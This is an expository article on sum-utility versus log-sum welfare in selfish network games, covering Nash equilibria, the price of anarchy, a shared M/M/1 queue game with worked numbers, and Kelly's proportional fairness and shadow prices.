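# Log-sum welfare and sum-utility welfare in selfish network games

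## What are sum-utility and log-sum welfare?

Sum-utility welfare and log-sum welfare are two ways of scoring how well a group of people has done. Both use each person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. Sum-utility welfare adds up the utilities, while log-sum welfare adds up their logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the utilities together. The choice of score matters in shared computer networks, where each user looks after their own traffic and an analyst must judge how good the result is for everybody.

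### Selfish network games

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, started from the observation that Internet users and service providers act selfishly, and no authority steers the network towards a social optimum such as the lowest total delay. A selfish network game is a mathematical model of that situation, with a set of users, the choices open to each user (such as a sending rate, a route or a server), and a utility function u_i for each user i. The function u_i assigns a number to every combination of all users' choices, because one user's delay depends on how much the others send.

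A user's best response is the choice that gives them the most utility, taking the other users' choices as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every user is playing a best response, so that no user gains by changing only their own choice. In symbols, if s_i is user i's choice and s_−i stands for everybody else's, the equilibrium condition is

u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(t, s_−i) for every user i and every alternative choice t.

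*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) sets out the standard version for players with finitely many options. Players may also pick an option by lottery, and they care about their expected utility. Every such game then has at least one equilibrium and may have several.

Suppose two users share a link, and each can send a little or a lot. The table gives invented utilities, with user 1's number first.

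| | User 2 sends a little | User 2 sends a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 sends a little** | 4, 4 | 1, 9 |
| **User 1 sends a lot** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If user 2 sends a little, user 1 gets 9 from sending a lot and 4 from sending a little. If user 2 sends a lot, user 1 gets 3 from sending a lot and 1 from sending a little. So user 1 does better by sending a lot, whatever user 2 does, and the same is true for user 2. The only equilibrium is (3, 3), although both users would be better off at (4, 4). Congestion tends to work like this because a user who sends more gets all the extra throughput, while everyone on the link bears the extra delay.

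### The two scores

For n users the definitions are

sum-utility welfare = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

log-sum welfare = log u_1 + log u_2 + … + log u_n = log(u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n).

The second line follows because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the outcome with the largest product also has the largest log-sum. (Logarithms here are natural, but any base above 1 gives the same ranking.) The n-th root of the product is the geometric mean of the utilities, known as Nash welfare. It is on the same scale as the utilities and ranks outcomes in the same order as the product.

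Sum-utility welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, is the default. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) treats the sum as the measure of a system's efficiency and fairness as a separate criterion. Recent work on network games often studies several scores together. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which agents occupy the points of a network and care how many neighbours they have. It examines how hard it is to maximise the total utility, the smallest utility and the Nash welfare. The paper describes Nash welfare as the geometric mean in its introduction and as the plain product in its formal definition, which makes no difference when the task is to find the best outcome.

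Sum-utility welfare ranks (9, 1) above (4, 4), because the sums are 10 and 8. Log-sum welfare ranks (4, 4) higher, because its product is 16 and the product of (9, 1) is 9.

Raising user i's utility u_i by a small amount d adds d to the sum, whoever the user is, but adds roughly d/u_i to the log-sum, so the same gain counts for more when the user has less. One extra unit raises the log-sum by 0.11 for a user at 9 and by 0.69 for a user at 1. For larger changes, the change in the log-sum depends on the factor by which each utility changes. Going from (4, 4) to (9, 1) multiplies the first user's utility by 2.25 and divides the second user's by 4, so the product of the utilities falls, and the log-sum falls with it.

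If the second user drops from 4 to 1, the sum exceeds its value at (4, 4) only when the first user gets more than 7, and the log-sum exceeds its value only when the first user gets more than 16. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh the loss even under log-sum welfare. For example, (17, 1) beats (4, 4) on both measures. The geometric mean of (9, 1) is 3, so it has the same log-sum welfare as the equilibrium (3, 3), even though total utility is 10 at (9, 1) and 6 at (3, 3).

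As a user's utility approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so an outcome that leaves any user at zero has a log-sum of minus infinity. A large enough gain to the other users can offset any loss that leaves a user above zero, but no gain can offset a utility of zero. For example, the log-sum ranks (1,000,000, 0) below (0.01, 0.01), though few people would call the second outcome better. The log-sum therefore makes sense only when utilities are positive, and the analyst has to decide which outcome counts as zero for each user (the zero point), such as getting no service.

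All of this concerns utilities, where more is better. Network models often use costs instead, such as delay, and minimising the sum of their logarithms can favour unequal outcomes. *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing* (Bilò, Monaco and colleagues, 2020) studies clients who each choose a server to finish their task quickly, and scores the result by the geometric mean of their completion times, where lower is better. The paper describes this as a balanced compromise between equity and efficiency whether one maximises or minimises, which seems doubtful for costs. If (9, 1) and (4, 4) are waiting times, their products are 9 and 16, so the geometric mean favours the unequal outcome, while the sum favours the equal one. For fairness, the logarithm is better applied to utilities.

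### The price of anarchy

With a score in hand, an analyst can ask how much a network loses because its users act selfishly. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum, and in the 2009 journal version of the same paper Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the name "price of anarchy" for the ratio. For a welfare score W it is

price of anarchy = W(best possible outcome) / W(worst equilibrium).

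For costs, the ratio is inverted, so in both cases 1 means selfishness does no harm and larger numbers mean more harm. The formula uses the worst equilibrium because a game may have several, and the model doesn't guarantee that users reach a good one.

The two-user game has only one equilibrium, (3, 3), so it is also the worst. By sum-utility welfare, the best outcome is (9, 1) or its mirror image, and the price of anarchy is 10/6, or about 1.67. By Nash welfare, the best outcome is (4, 4), and the price of anarchy is 4/3, or about 1.33. The users behave the same way in both calculations, but the welfare measure changes, and with it the best outcome to which the equilibrium is compared.

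The price of anarchy should not be a ratio of the log-sums themselves, because that ratio depends on the units of utility. In the example it is log 16 / log 9, about 1.26. If utility is measured in units ten times as large, 4 becomes 0.4 and 3 becomes 0.3, both logarithms turn negative, and the ratio is 0.76, as if the equilibrium were better than the optimum. *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari, 2011), which uses log-sum welfare for a game about a shared queue, deals with these negative values by undoing the logarithm before dividing, which amounts to comparing products. Bilò and colleagues compared geometric means, and pointed out that a bound on a ratio of logarithms does not directly bound the ratio of the quantities inside them. With n users, the ratio of products is the ratio of geometric means raised to the power n (16/9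 against 4/3 in the example), so a price of anarchy for log-sum welfare is hard to interpret without knowing which ratio was used.

### The logarithm changes the score and leaves the game alone

Switching from the sum to the log-sum doesn't change what the users want or do, because they don't base their choices on the score. Even replacing u_i with log u_i in the game itself leaves the equilibria unchanged, because whichever choice makes u_i largest also makes log u_i largest. In the table, the utilities 9, 4, 3 and 1 become 2.20, 1.39, 1.10 and 0, and sending a lot still beats sending a little in both columns.

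Gai and colleagues make this argument for their queue, so they could use the same equilibrium for both of their welfare functions. The argument applies to choices that users make without randomising. When users care about expected utility, a theorem by Tewolde implies that taking logarithms can change the equilibria of some games.

### Three things that log-sum welfare is not

Several formulas use both a log and a sum, and some of them rank outcomes quite differently. The table compares four scores on the two earlier outcomes.

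| Score | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10 | 8 | (9, 1) |
| Sum of logarithms (log-sum welfare) | 2.20 | 2.77 | (4, 4) |
| Logarithm of the sum | 2.30 | 2.08 | (9, 1) |
| Log-sum-exp | 9.00 | 4.69 | (9, 1) |

**The logarithm of the sum**, log(u_1 + … + u_n), ranks outcomes exactly as the plain sum does because the logarithm preserves order. It has no aversion to inequality, since adding the utilities first discards the information about who has what.

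**Log-sum-exp** is log(e^x_1 + … + e^x_n), a function common in machine learning. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) shows that its value lies between the largest of the n inputs and that input plus log n. Applied to utilities, it approximates the utility of the best-off user, which makes it nearly the opposite of log-sum welfare in spirit. Applied to the logarithms of positive numbers, it returns the logarithm of their sum (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024).

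Transport economists add to the confusion by calling a different welfare measure the "logsum". *The logsum as an evaluation measure* (de Jong, Daly and colleagues, 2005) reviews its use in judging projects such as new rail lines. It is a log-sum-exp over the options open to a single traveller (train, car, another destination), and under the usual assumptions about how travellers choose, it gives the traveller's expected benefit from having those options. For the whole population, the analyst takes an ordinary sum of the travellers' logsums, weighted by how many people each one represents, so the logarithm applies only within each person's choices.

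**A plain sum of utilities that are already logarithmic** is the hardest of the three to spot, because the formula can look identical. If each user's utility is the logarithm of their sending rate, u_i = log x_i, then sum-utility welfare is log x_1 + … + log x_n, which is a log-sum of rates. Much of the networking theory of proportional fairness takes this form. The logarithm here describes how much a user values extra speed, and was not added by the analyst. Applying log-sum welfare to the same users would mean taking the logarithm a second time. If (9, 1) and (4, 4) are rates, the sum of utilities is 2.20 for the first and 2.77 for the second, which favours equal rates. The log-sum of the utilities at (9, 1) is minus infinity, because the user with rate 1 has utility log 1 = 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

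In a result about "logarithmic utility", the logarithm may be in the users' preferences or in the score. Only a logarithm in the preferences affects behaviour, because it changes how a user trades speed against anything else they care about, such as price or delay, and so it can change the equilibrium.

### What "fairness" means here

Gai and colleagues used both scores on the same game, in which several users send packets to a single server and each wants high throughput and low delay. They started with the sum, the common measure of a system's efficiency. They then added the log-sum because the sum does not show whether users are treated fairly, and wrote that a logarithmic function "would ensure" fair treatment.

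Log-sum welfare penalizes very unequal outcomes, but "ensure" is a strong word for the fairness this provides. The penalty is mild when the gap between users is small and becomes absolute only when someone is left with nothing. A user can still end up with a seventeenth of what another user gets if the alternative would reduce total utility enough. Fairness could also mean equal shares, shares in line with need or payment, or the absence of envy, none of which is part of the formula. The main question is how far log-sum welfare secures fairness even in its limited sense, and the answer depends on which combinations of utilities a network allows.

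## How do the two optima differ when users share a queue?

In the queue game of Gai and colleagues, several users send packets to one server, and each chooses a sending rate. The game can be solved by hand, including the exact set of utilities that the users can have at the same time. Log-sum and sum-utility welfare are highest at the same total traffic, but they differ in how that traffic is divided among the users. If users care enough about throughput, sum-utility welfare is highest when only one user sends packets.

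### The server, the delay and the utilities

Each user i chooses only the average rate λ_i at which they send packets. The server takes packets in order of arrival and can serve μ per unit of time on average. Packets arrive independently at random times (a Poisson process), and service times are exponentially distributed, which makes this an M/M/1 queue.

Write Λ for the total rate λ_1 + … + λ_m of the m users. Λ has to stay below μ, or the queue grows forever. Even below μ there is some queueing, because packets sometimes arrive in bunches. The average number of packets in the system, waiting or in service, is Λ/(μ − Λ). By a general result called Little's law, that number equals the arrival rate Λ times the average time a packet spends there, so

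delay = 1/(μ − Λ).

The denominator μ − Λ is the server's spare capacity. If μ = 6, the delay is 1/3 at a total rate of 3, 1 at a rate of 5, and 10 at a rate of 5.9. Every user's packets have the same average delay, no matter who sends most of the traffic.

Each user's utility is their power, a standard measure in congestion control. Mankin and Ramakrishnan (1991), in *Gateway Congestion Control Survey*, define it as throughput raised to an exponent, divided by delay. No packets get lost in this model, so throughput is the sending rate, and dividing by the delay is the same as multiplying by the spare capacity:

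u_i = λ_i^a (μ − Λ).

The throughput exponent a sets the trade-off between throughput and delay. To double their throughput, a user would accept at most twice the delay if a = 1, four times the delay if a = 2, and about 1.4 times the delay if a = 0.5. Power is a rough description of what people want from a network. Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991), in *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, point out that real applications often have a hard limit on delay, which the formula leaves out.

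### The equilibrium

Suppose user i raises their rate by 1%. The factor λ_i^a goes up by about a percent. The extra traffic also uses up spare capacity, and the loss is λ_i/(μ − Λ) percent of it. The user gains from sending more as long as a is bigger than λ_i/(μ − Λ), and loses once it is smaller. So the best response is the rate at which

λ_i = a(μ − Λ).

(Calculus gives the same answer: the derivative of u_i with respect to λ_i is λ_i^(a−1) [a(μ − Λ) − λ_i], which is positive below this rate and negative above it.)

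The right-hand side is the same for every user, so at equilibrium all of them send at the same rate. With m users at a common rate λ, the total is mλ and the condition becomes λ = a(μ − mλ), which gives

equilibrium rate = aμ/(am + 1).

With μ = 6, two users and a = 2, each user sends 12/5 = 2.4, so the total is 4.8, the spare capacity is 1.2, and each user's utility is 2.4² × 1.2 = 6.912. As a check that neither user gains by changing their rate, suppose one stays at 2.4. The other would get 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 by sending 2 and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 by sending 3, both less than 6.912.

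The delay at equilibrium is (am + 1)/μ, so it keeps growing as users join. In the example it is 0.83 with two users and would be 3.5 with ten.

### Both optima have the same total rate

To find the optima, it helps to separate how much traffic there is from how the users divide it. Let p_i = λ_i/Λ be user i's share of the total, so that the shares add up to 1. Then u_i = p_i^a × Λ^a(μ − Λ), and the two kinds of welfare become

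sum-utility welfare = Λ^a(μ − Λ) × (p_1^a + … + p_m^a)

log-sum welfare = m log[Λ^a(μ − Λ)] + a log(p_1 × … × p_m).

In both lines the total rate appears only through Λ^a(μ − Λ), and the shares appear only in the other part. An analyst can therefore choose the total and the shares separately, and the best total is the same for both. It is the rate a single user would choose if they had the server to themselves:

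optimal total rate = aμ/(a + 1).

For a = 1 this is half the server's capacity. Tsai and Kleinrock (2025) start from the same half-load result for one stream of traffic in *Computer network optimization using the power metric for multiple flows*, then extend the analysis to several streams.

The equilibrium total, amμ/(am + 1), is higher than the optimum by either welfare standard whenever there are at least two users. In the example it is 4.8, and the optimum is 4. Gai and colleagues designed a scheme in which the server drops packets because selfish users overload it in this way.

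### How to divide the total

For sum-utility welfare, the best division maximizes p_1^a + … + p_m^a, and it depends on a.

If a is above 1, raising a share between 0 and 1 to the power a makes it smaller. The powers then add up to less than 1 unless one user has a share of 1, so the sum is highest when one user sends everything. In the example, with a total rate of 4, the equal split (2, 2) gives utilities of 8 and 8, which add up to 16, the lowest sum of any split. The split (3, 1) gives 18 and 2, for a sum of 20, and (4, 0) gives 32 and 0, for a sum of 32.

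If a = 1, the shares add up to 1 however the users divide the traffic, so every division of a given total gives the same sum of utilities. With μ = 6, the best total traffic is 3, and utilities of (4.5, 4.5), (6, 3) and (9, 0) all add up to 9.

If a is below 1, each additional unit of throughput is worth less to a user than the one before. Moving some of the rate from a heavier sender to a lighter one therefore raises the sum of utilities, which is highest when the rate is split equally.

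For log-sum welfare, the task is to make the product p_1 × … × p_m as large as possible, and a has no effect on the answer. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the m-th root of a product of non-negative numbers is at most their average, and that the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. Here the average share is always 1/m, so

(p_1 × … × p_m)^(1/m) ≤ 1/m,

and the product reaches that ceiling only if everybody has the share 1/m. For two users the inequality follows from p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², which is largest at p = 1/2. The same calculation is enough for more users. If two shares differ, replacing both with their average leaves the total alone and raises the product, so no unequal division can be the best one. Hence

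log-sum optimal rate = aμ/(m(a + 1)) for every user and every a.

With μ = 6 and two users, the utilities at the two optima are as follows.

| Exponent a | Best total rate | Utilities at the sum optimum | Utilities at the log-sum optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 1 | 3 | any division, adding up to 9 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 32, 0 | 8, 8 |

The two optima conflict only when a is above 1. At a = 1 the logarithm breaks a tie among the sum-utility optima, and below 1 the two optima are the same. So an analyst who thinks that users of this queue care mostly about delay doesn't need log-sum welfare to get an equal split.

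### From the equilibrium to each optimum

For a = 2, the move from selfish play to an optimum looks very different depending on which optimum it is.

| Outcome | Rates | Delay | Utilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.4, 2.4 | 0.83 | 6.912, 6.912 | 13.8 | 47.8 |
| Log-sum optimum | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 8, 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Sum optimum | 4, 0 | 0.5 | 32, 0 | 32 | 0 |

When the users move from the Nash equilibrium to the log-sum optimum, each cuts its rate by a sixth, the delay falls by 40%, and each user's utility rises by about 16%. Both would agree to this if they could trust each other to keep to it. Neither would do it alone, because when one user sends 2, the other's best response is 2(6 − 2)/3 ≈ 2.67.

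At the sum optimum, one user gets more than four times their equilibrium utility and the other gets none. The second user would never agree to this without compensation, which the model does not include. Because that user was doing fairly well at equilibrium, the efficient outcome here is much less fair than the selfish one.

The sum optimum for a = 2 also depends on treating power as a quantity of benefit that can be added across people. Taking the square root of every utility, like taking its logarithm, leaves the users' choices unchanged. But the sum of the square roots is √8 + √8 ≈ 5.66 at (8, 8) and √32 + 0 ≈ 5.66 at (32, 0), so sum-utility welfare would be equal at the two points. When users are identical, taking square roots doesn't change the log-sum ranking, because log √u is half of log u and every term is halved. The case for excluding one user therefore needs a claim about how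 much people benefit, and their behaviour at the queue can't support that claim.

### The shape of the utility set

The same algebra gives the full utility set. Since u_i^(1/a) = λ_i(μ − Λ)^(1/a), adding over the users gives Λ(μ − Λ)^(1/a), which depends only on the total and peaks at the optimal total rate. In the example this means that the users can have any pair of non-negative utilities with

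√u_1 + √u_2 ≤ √32.

The points (32, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 32) are all on the boundary. A straight line from (32, 0) to (0, 32) passes through (16, 16), which is far outside the set, so the boundary curves inwards towards the origin as long as the users don't take turns having the server to themselves. For a = 1 the boundary is a straight line, and for a below 1 it curves outwards.

Outcomes with the same sum lie on a straight line. If the boundary curves inward toward the origin, the highest such line that reaches the set meets it only at the two ends, where one user gets nothing. Weighting one user's utility more than the other's tilts the line, but the best point is still at one end. Outcomes with the same product lie on a curve that is more sharply curved inward than the boundary, whatever a is, and the highest such curve that reaches the set touches it at (8, 8).

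Su and van der Schaar (2009), in *Linearly Coupled Communication Games*, point out that in a class of games that includes this one, weighted sums of utilities can miss part of the Pareto boundary, the outcomes at which no user can gain without another losing. This can happen because the utility set may not be convex (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points). The set of logarithms of utilities is convex, so weighted sums of logarithms reach the whole boundary. An analyst can therefore give one user priority without shutting out the others by weighting the logarithms, whereas weighting the utilities cannot achieve this when *a* is above 1.

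### Users with different exponents

So far every user has had the same exponent. Gai and colleagues derive their optima only for that case, though a queue that carries both file transfers and phone calls would have users with very different exponents.

Give user i the exponent a_i, and let A be the sum of all the exponents. The best response is still the user's exponent times the spare capacity, so λ_i = a_i(μ − Λ). Adding this up over the users gives Λ = A(μ − Λ), so the spare capacity is μ/(A + 1) and

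equilibrium rate of user i = a_i μ/(A + 1).

For the log-sum optimum, consider again a 1% increase in user i's rate. It raises that user's utility by about a_i percent and takes λ_i/(μ − Λ) percent off the utility of each of the m users. The log-sum adds up percentage changes, so at the optimum a_i = mλ_i/(μ − Λ), which gives

log-sum optimal rate of user i = a_i μ/(A + m).

Su and van der Schaar give the same equilibrium and a formula for the log-sum with any weights, which reduces to this one when the weights are equal.

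Rates are proportional to a_i at both the equilibrium and the log-sum optimum, so a user who sends ten times as much as another at one also does at the other. From equilibrium to the optimum, every rate is multiplied by (A + 1)/(A + m), and the spare capacity is multiplied by m(A + 1)/(A + m).

Shrinking all the rates together doesn't help everyone, though. With μ = 6 and two users:

| Exponents | Equilibrium rates | Log-sum optimal rates | Change in utilities |
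|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.4, 2.4 | 2, 2 | +16%, +16% |
| 3 and 1 | 3.6, 1.2 | 3, 1 | −4%, +39% |
| 5 and 0.5 | 4.62, 0.46 | 4, 0.4 | −15%, +61% |

In the last row both users cut their rates by 13%, and the spare capacity goes up from 0.92 to 1.6. The second user cares mostly about delay and is much better off. The first user is worse off because their exponent of 5 magnifies the rate cut. 0.867 to the fifth power is 0.49, and multiplying by 1.73 for the increase in spare capacity gives 0.85. With two users, one of them loses whenever their exponent is more than roughly 70% of the total, so even moderate preferences, such as exponents of 3 and 1, are enough.

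Every user can gain when the group is less lopsided. Su and van der Schaar give an example with three users whose exponents are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and whose packets put different loads on the server. Their utilities are 9%, 33% and 63% higher at the log-sum optimum than at the equilibrium, so the user with the smallest exponent again gains most.

Selfish users would not necessarily all accept the log-sum optimum. To find an agreement they would accept, Mazumdar and colleagues consider maximising the product of the users' gains over the equilibrium instead of the product of their utilities. By construction, every user does better than at the equilibrium. With exponents 3 and 1, the rates are about 3.2 and 0.87, and the utilities rise by 13% and 16%. This method rewards the user who was already sending three times as much, and whether it is fairer depends on whether one thinks the selfish outcome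 is a legitimate starting point for bargaining.

Sum-utility welfare does worse when exponents differ, because its optimum can depend on the units. With exponents 3 and 1 and a server that handles 6 packets per millisecond, the sum is highest when the first user sends 4.5 and the second sends nothing. In packets per microsecond, the same server's service rate μ is 0.006. Cubing rates this small makes the first user's utility tiny compared with the second's, so the sum is now highest when only the second user sends. A change of units only adds a constant to each user's log-utility, so it doesn't change the log-sum optimum.

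### Where the equal split comes from

When users are identical, the selfish equilibrium is already an equal split, so the logarithm explains little of the equality. Mazumdar and colleagues note that a competitive equilibrium of this kind denies nobody access and gives equal throughput to users with the same objectives, so one could call it fair, although it is inefficient.

Every user has a positive rate at the log-sum optimum, whatever the exponents are, because a utility of zero would make the log-sum minus infinity. Mazumdar and colleagues proved for a = 1 that this extends to whole networks of such queues, where exactly one set of rates maximises the product of powers and every rate in it is positive. The guarantee is weak, because a positive rate can still be very small, as it is for a user with an exponent of 0.01.

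Maximising the smallest utility instead of the sum of logarithms would also lead to (8, 8), since by symmetry any objective that penalises inequality strongly enough is best at the equal split.

When users differ, how much each one gets at the log-sum optimum depends on how their utilities are written. The formula for power puts the exponent a_i on throughput and none on delay, but the same preferences can be written as λ_i(μ − Λ)^(1/a_i). Each user still ranks outcomes the same way, so behaviour and the equilibrium don't change, but the log-sum optimum now gives everyone the same rate. For exponents 3 and 1 and μ = 6, both users send 1.8, whereas under the original formula they send 3 and 1. Measured by the original formula, the first user's utility is then 75% below its equilibrium level and the second user's is three times its equilibrium level. Rewriting the utilities this way is equivalent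 to giving each user's logarithm the weight 1/a_i, and I don't see anything in the game that makes one set of weights more correct than the other.

The equal split also depends on the server treating all packets alike. Tsai and Kleinrock compare arrival order with strict priority, under which one user's packets go ahead of the other's and even interrupt them in service. Their delay formulas, with μ = 6, two users and a = 1, give a log-sum optimum under strict priority in which the favoured user sends 1.2 and the other sends 2.4. Their utilities are 5.76 and 4.61, both higher than the 4.5 each user gets from the equal split under arrival order.

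## What does proportional fairness say about sharing a network?

The queue game had a single server, and every packet passed through it once. In a larger network some traffic crosses many links and some crosses only one, so two users who send at the same rate can take up very different amounts of capacity. In 1997 Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed a way to divide capacity in such a network and called it proportional fairness. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates. This sum is log-sum welfare if each user's utility is their rate, but it may not be for other utilities.

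### Links, routes and rates

Kelly's network is a set of links, where link j can carry at most c_j units of traffic per second. User r sends at rate x_r along a fixed route, which is a list of links. An allocation gives every user a rate. It is feasible if no rate is negative and the traffic fits on every link:

sum of x_r over all users whose route includes link j ≤ c_j, for every link j.

User r's utility U_r(x_r) depends only on their own rate. In the queue it also depended on what everybody else sent, through the delay, but here a crowded link only limits the rates. Kelly also assumes that each extra unit of rate increases a user's utility, but by less than the unit before it. Engineers call this kind of traffic elastic, and file transfers are the usual example.

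An operator who knew all the utility functions could find the feasible rates that give the highest total utility. Nazerzadeh (2006) points out in *Shadow Prices, Proportional Fairness, and Stability* that the operator is unlikely to know them. Proportional fairness doesn't require knowing the utility functions, because it is defined only in terms of rates.

### The definition, and why it leads to the logarithm

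A feasible allocation x is proportionally fair if all its rates are positive and, for every other feasible allocation y,

sum over users of (y_r − x_r)/x_r ≤ 0.

Each term is one user's gain or loss as a fraction of what they had. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 10 and have rates (8, 2). Moving to (7, 3) lowers the first user's rate by 12.5% and raises the second's by 50%. These changes add up to +37.5%, so (8, 2) is not proportionally fair. The allocation (5, 5) is proportionally fair because whatever percentage one user gains by moving away from it, the other loses at least as much.

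Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, proves that every network of this kind has exactly one proportionally fair allocation, and that it is the one with the largest sum of log x_r. The proof below uses the fact that the curve of the logarithm lies under each of its tangent lines and touches it at one point:

log y ≤ log x + (y − x)/x, with equality only if y = x.

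Take a proportionally fair allocation x and any other feasible allocation y. Adding up the inequality over all users gives

sum of log y_r − sum of log x_r < sum of (y_r − x_r)/x_r ≤ 0.

So x has a larger log-sum than any other feasible allocation. There can't be two proportionally fair allocations, since each would need a larger log-sum than the other.

Conversely, any allocation x that maximises the log-sum is proportionally fair. Such an x exists because the feasible set is closed and bounded. All its rates are positive, since a rate of zero would make the log-sum minus infinity. For any other feasible y, every point on the straight line from x to y is feasible, because the capacity limits are linear. As the allocation starts to move along this line, the log-sum changes by the sum over users of (y_r − x_r)/x_r per unit of t, where t is the fraction of the way moved. If this sum were positive,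 a small enough step would raise the log-sum above its maximum. So the sum is zero or negative for every feasible y, which is the definition of proportional fairness.

The second half of the proof fails if the straight line from x to y leaves the feasible set, as it did in the queue game with a = 2. Moving from the log-sum optimum there, (8, 8), to (32, 0) gives one user 300% more and takes 100% from the other, which adds up to +200%. So (8, 8) maximises the product of the utilities but isn't proportionally fair. No other point in that utility set is proportionally fair either, because by the first half of the proof such a point would have to be the log-sum optimum. Proportional fairness and log-sum optimality are equivalent for rates on links, where the feasible set is always convex, but this can't be assumed for utilities.

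The same argument works if we multiply each user r's percentage change by a positive weight w_r. The allocation that satisfies this weighted condition maximises the sum of w_r log x_r.

### One long flow and several short ones

The standard example is a line of L links, each with capacity 1. One long flow crosses all of them, and each link also carries a short flow that uses only that link. If the long flow has rate x_0, each short flow should get the remaining 1 − x_0.

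The total rate is x_0 + L(1 − x_0). With two or more links, it falls as x_0 rises, because each unit for the long flow displaces a unit on every link. Maximising the total therefore gives the long flow nothing. The log-sum is log x_0 + L log(1 − x_0), which is largest when 1/x_0 = L/(1 − x_0), so x_0 = 1/(L + 1). Under max-min fairness, no flow can gain without reducing the rate of a flow that has no more than it does, so every flow gets half a link.

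| Objective | Long flow | Each short flow | Total for L = 2 | Total for L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total rate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/(L + 1) | L/(L + 1) | 5/3 | 9.2 |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5.5 |

With two links, moving the long flow 0.1 below its max-min allocation of 1/2 reduces its rate by 20% and raises the rate of each of the two short flows by 20%, so the percentage changes add up to +20%. At the proportionally fair allocation, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the same cut reduces the long flow's rate by 30% and raises each short flow's rate by 15%, so the changes add up to zero.

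Le Boudec explains that the long flow gets a smaller rate because it uses more of the network. Here, the smaller rate exactly offsets the larger number of links. The long flow takes 1/(L + 1) on each of L links, for a total of L/(L + 1) units of capacity, and a short flow takes L/(L + 1) on its only link. Proportional fairness therefore gives every flow the same total capacity.

It is less clear whether this is fair to the long flow's user. With ten links, the long flow gets a tenth of what a short flow gets. Its user may have done nothing to deserve this, because the network's routing usually determines how many links their traffic crosses. Harks and Poschwatta (2008), in *Congestion control in utility fair networks*, give this as a reason a designer might want to compensate for the effect.

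The gap also depends on how crowded the links are. In another of Le Boudec's examples, two links have capacity 10 each. One long flow crosses both, the first link has one short flow, and the second has nine. Max-min fairness gives the long flow 1, the short flow on the first link 9, and the other nine flows 1 each. The proportionally fair rates are about 0.91, 9.09 and 1.01. The two allocations are nearly the same because the second link is much more crowded than the first, so also crossing the first link lowers the long flow's rate only slightly.

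More generally, suppose n_0 long flows cross every link in a line of unit-capacity links, and n_j short flows use only link j. Virtamo's *Fairness* gives each long flow's rate as 1/(n_0 + the sum of all the n_j) under proportional fairness and 1/(n_0 + the largest n_j) under max-min fairness. Adding a short flow to any link therefore slows the long flows under proportional fairness, but under max-min fairness it slows them only if no other link has more short flows.

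### Shadow prices

The shadow price μ_j of link j is the gain in the objective from one more unit of capacity on that link. When the objective is the weighted sum w_r log x_r, a little more rate for user r adds w_r/x_r per unit to the objective. It also takes a unit of capacity from every link on the route, which costs the objective the sum of those links' shadow prices. At the optimum the gain and the cost have to be equal, or shifting some rate would help. Hence

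x_r = w_r / (sum of μ_j over the links on user r's route).

A link with capacity to spare has a shadow price of zero, since more of it would help nobody.

In the two-link line with all weights equal to 1, each short flow has rate 2/3, so each link's price is 3/2. The long flow's price is the sum of the two, 3, so its rate is 1/3. In Le Boudec's uneven example, the first link's price is about 0.11 and the second's is 0.99, so crossing the first link raises the long flow's price by only a ninth.

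The weights can offset any effect of a flow's route on its rate. In the line network, the long flow's rate is w_0 divided by the sum of all the weights, including its own. A weight of L for the long flow and 1 for each short flow gives every flow a rate of one half, which is the max-min allocation. Kelly shows in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* that suitable weights can produce any allocation in which every user has a positive rate, if the network's cost of carrying traffic is included in the trade-off. Calling an allocation proportionally fair for some weights therefore says very little unless the weights are justified.

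### When users choose their own weights

When all weights are equal, the network maximises the log-sum welfare of rates. In Kelly's second theorem, each user sets their own weight by choosing how much to pay, and the same rule leads to a different optimum.

User r pays w_r per second. The network takes the payments as weights and chooses the feasible rates that maximise the sum of w_r log x_r. By the formula for the rates, this amounts to charging user r a price per unit of rate, λ_r, equal to the sum of the shadow prices along their route. The user treats λ_r as fixed, knows that a payment of w_r buys a rate of w_r/λ_r, and chooses w_r to maximise

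U_r(w_r/λ_r) − w_r.

At an equilibrium, each user's payment is the best one at the current prices, and the payments together produce those prices and the rates. By the theorem, the equilibrium rates maximise the plain sum of utilities, U_1(x_1) + U_2(x_2) + …, over all feasible allocations.

Setting the derivative of the user's objective to zero gives U_r′(x_r) = λ_r, where the price λ_r is the sum of the shadow prices on the route. Each user therefore buys rate until the last unit is worth exactly its price. This means that the value of a little more rate equals the value of the capacity it would take up, which is the first-order condition for maximising the sum of utilities. Because the utilities are concave, this condition is sufficient for a maximum. The logarithm does not appear in it. Its only role is to make the network divide capacity in proportion to payments, so that everybody on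 the same link pays the same price.

Two users with utilities U_1 = 4√x_1 and U_2 = 2√x_2 share a single link of capacity 5. At a price of 1, the first user's best payment is 4 and the second's is 1. These payments buy rates of 4 and 1, which fill the link, so this is the equilibrium.

| Weights | Rates | Utilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the users (4 and 1) | 4, 1 | 8, 2 | 10 | 16 |
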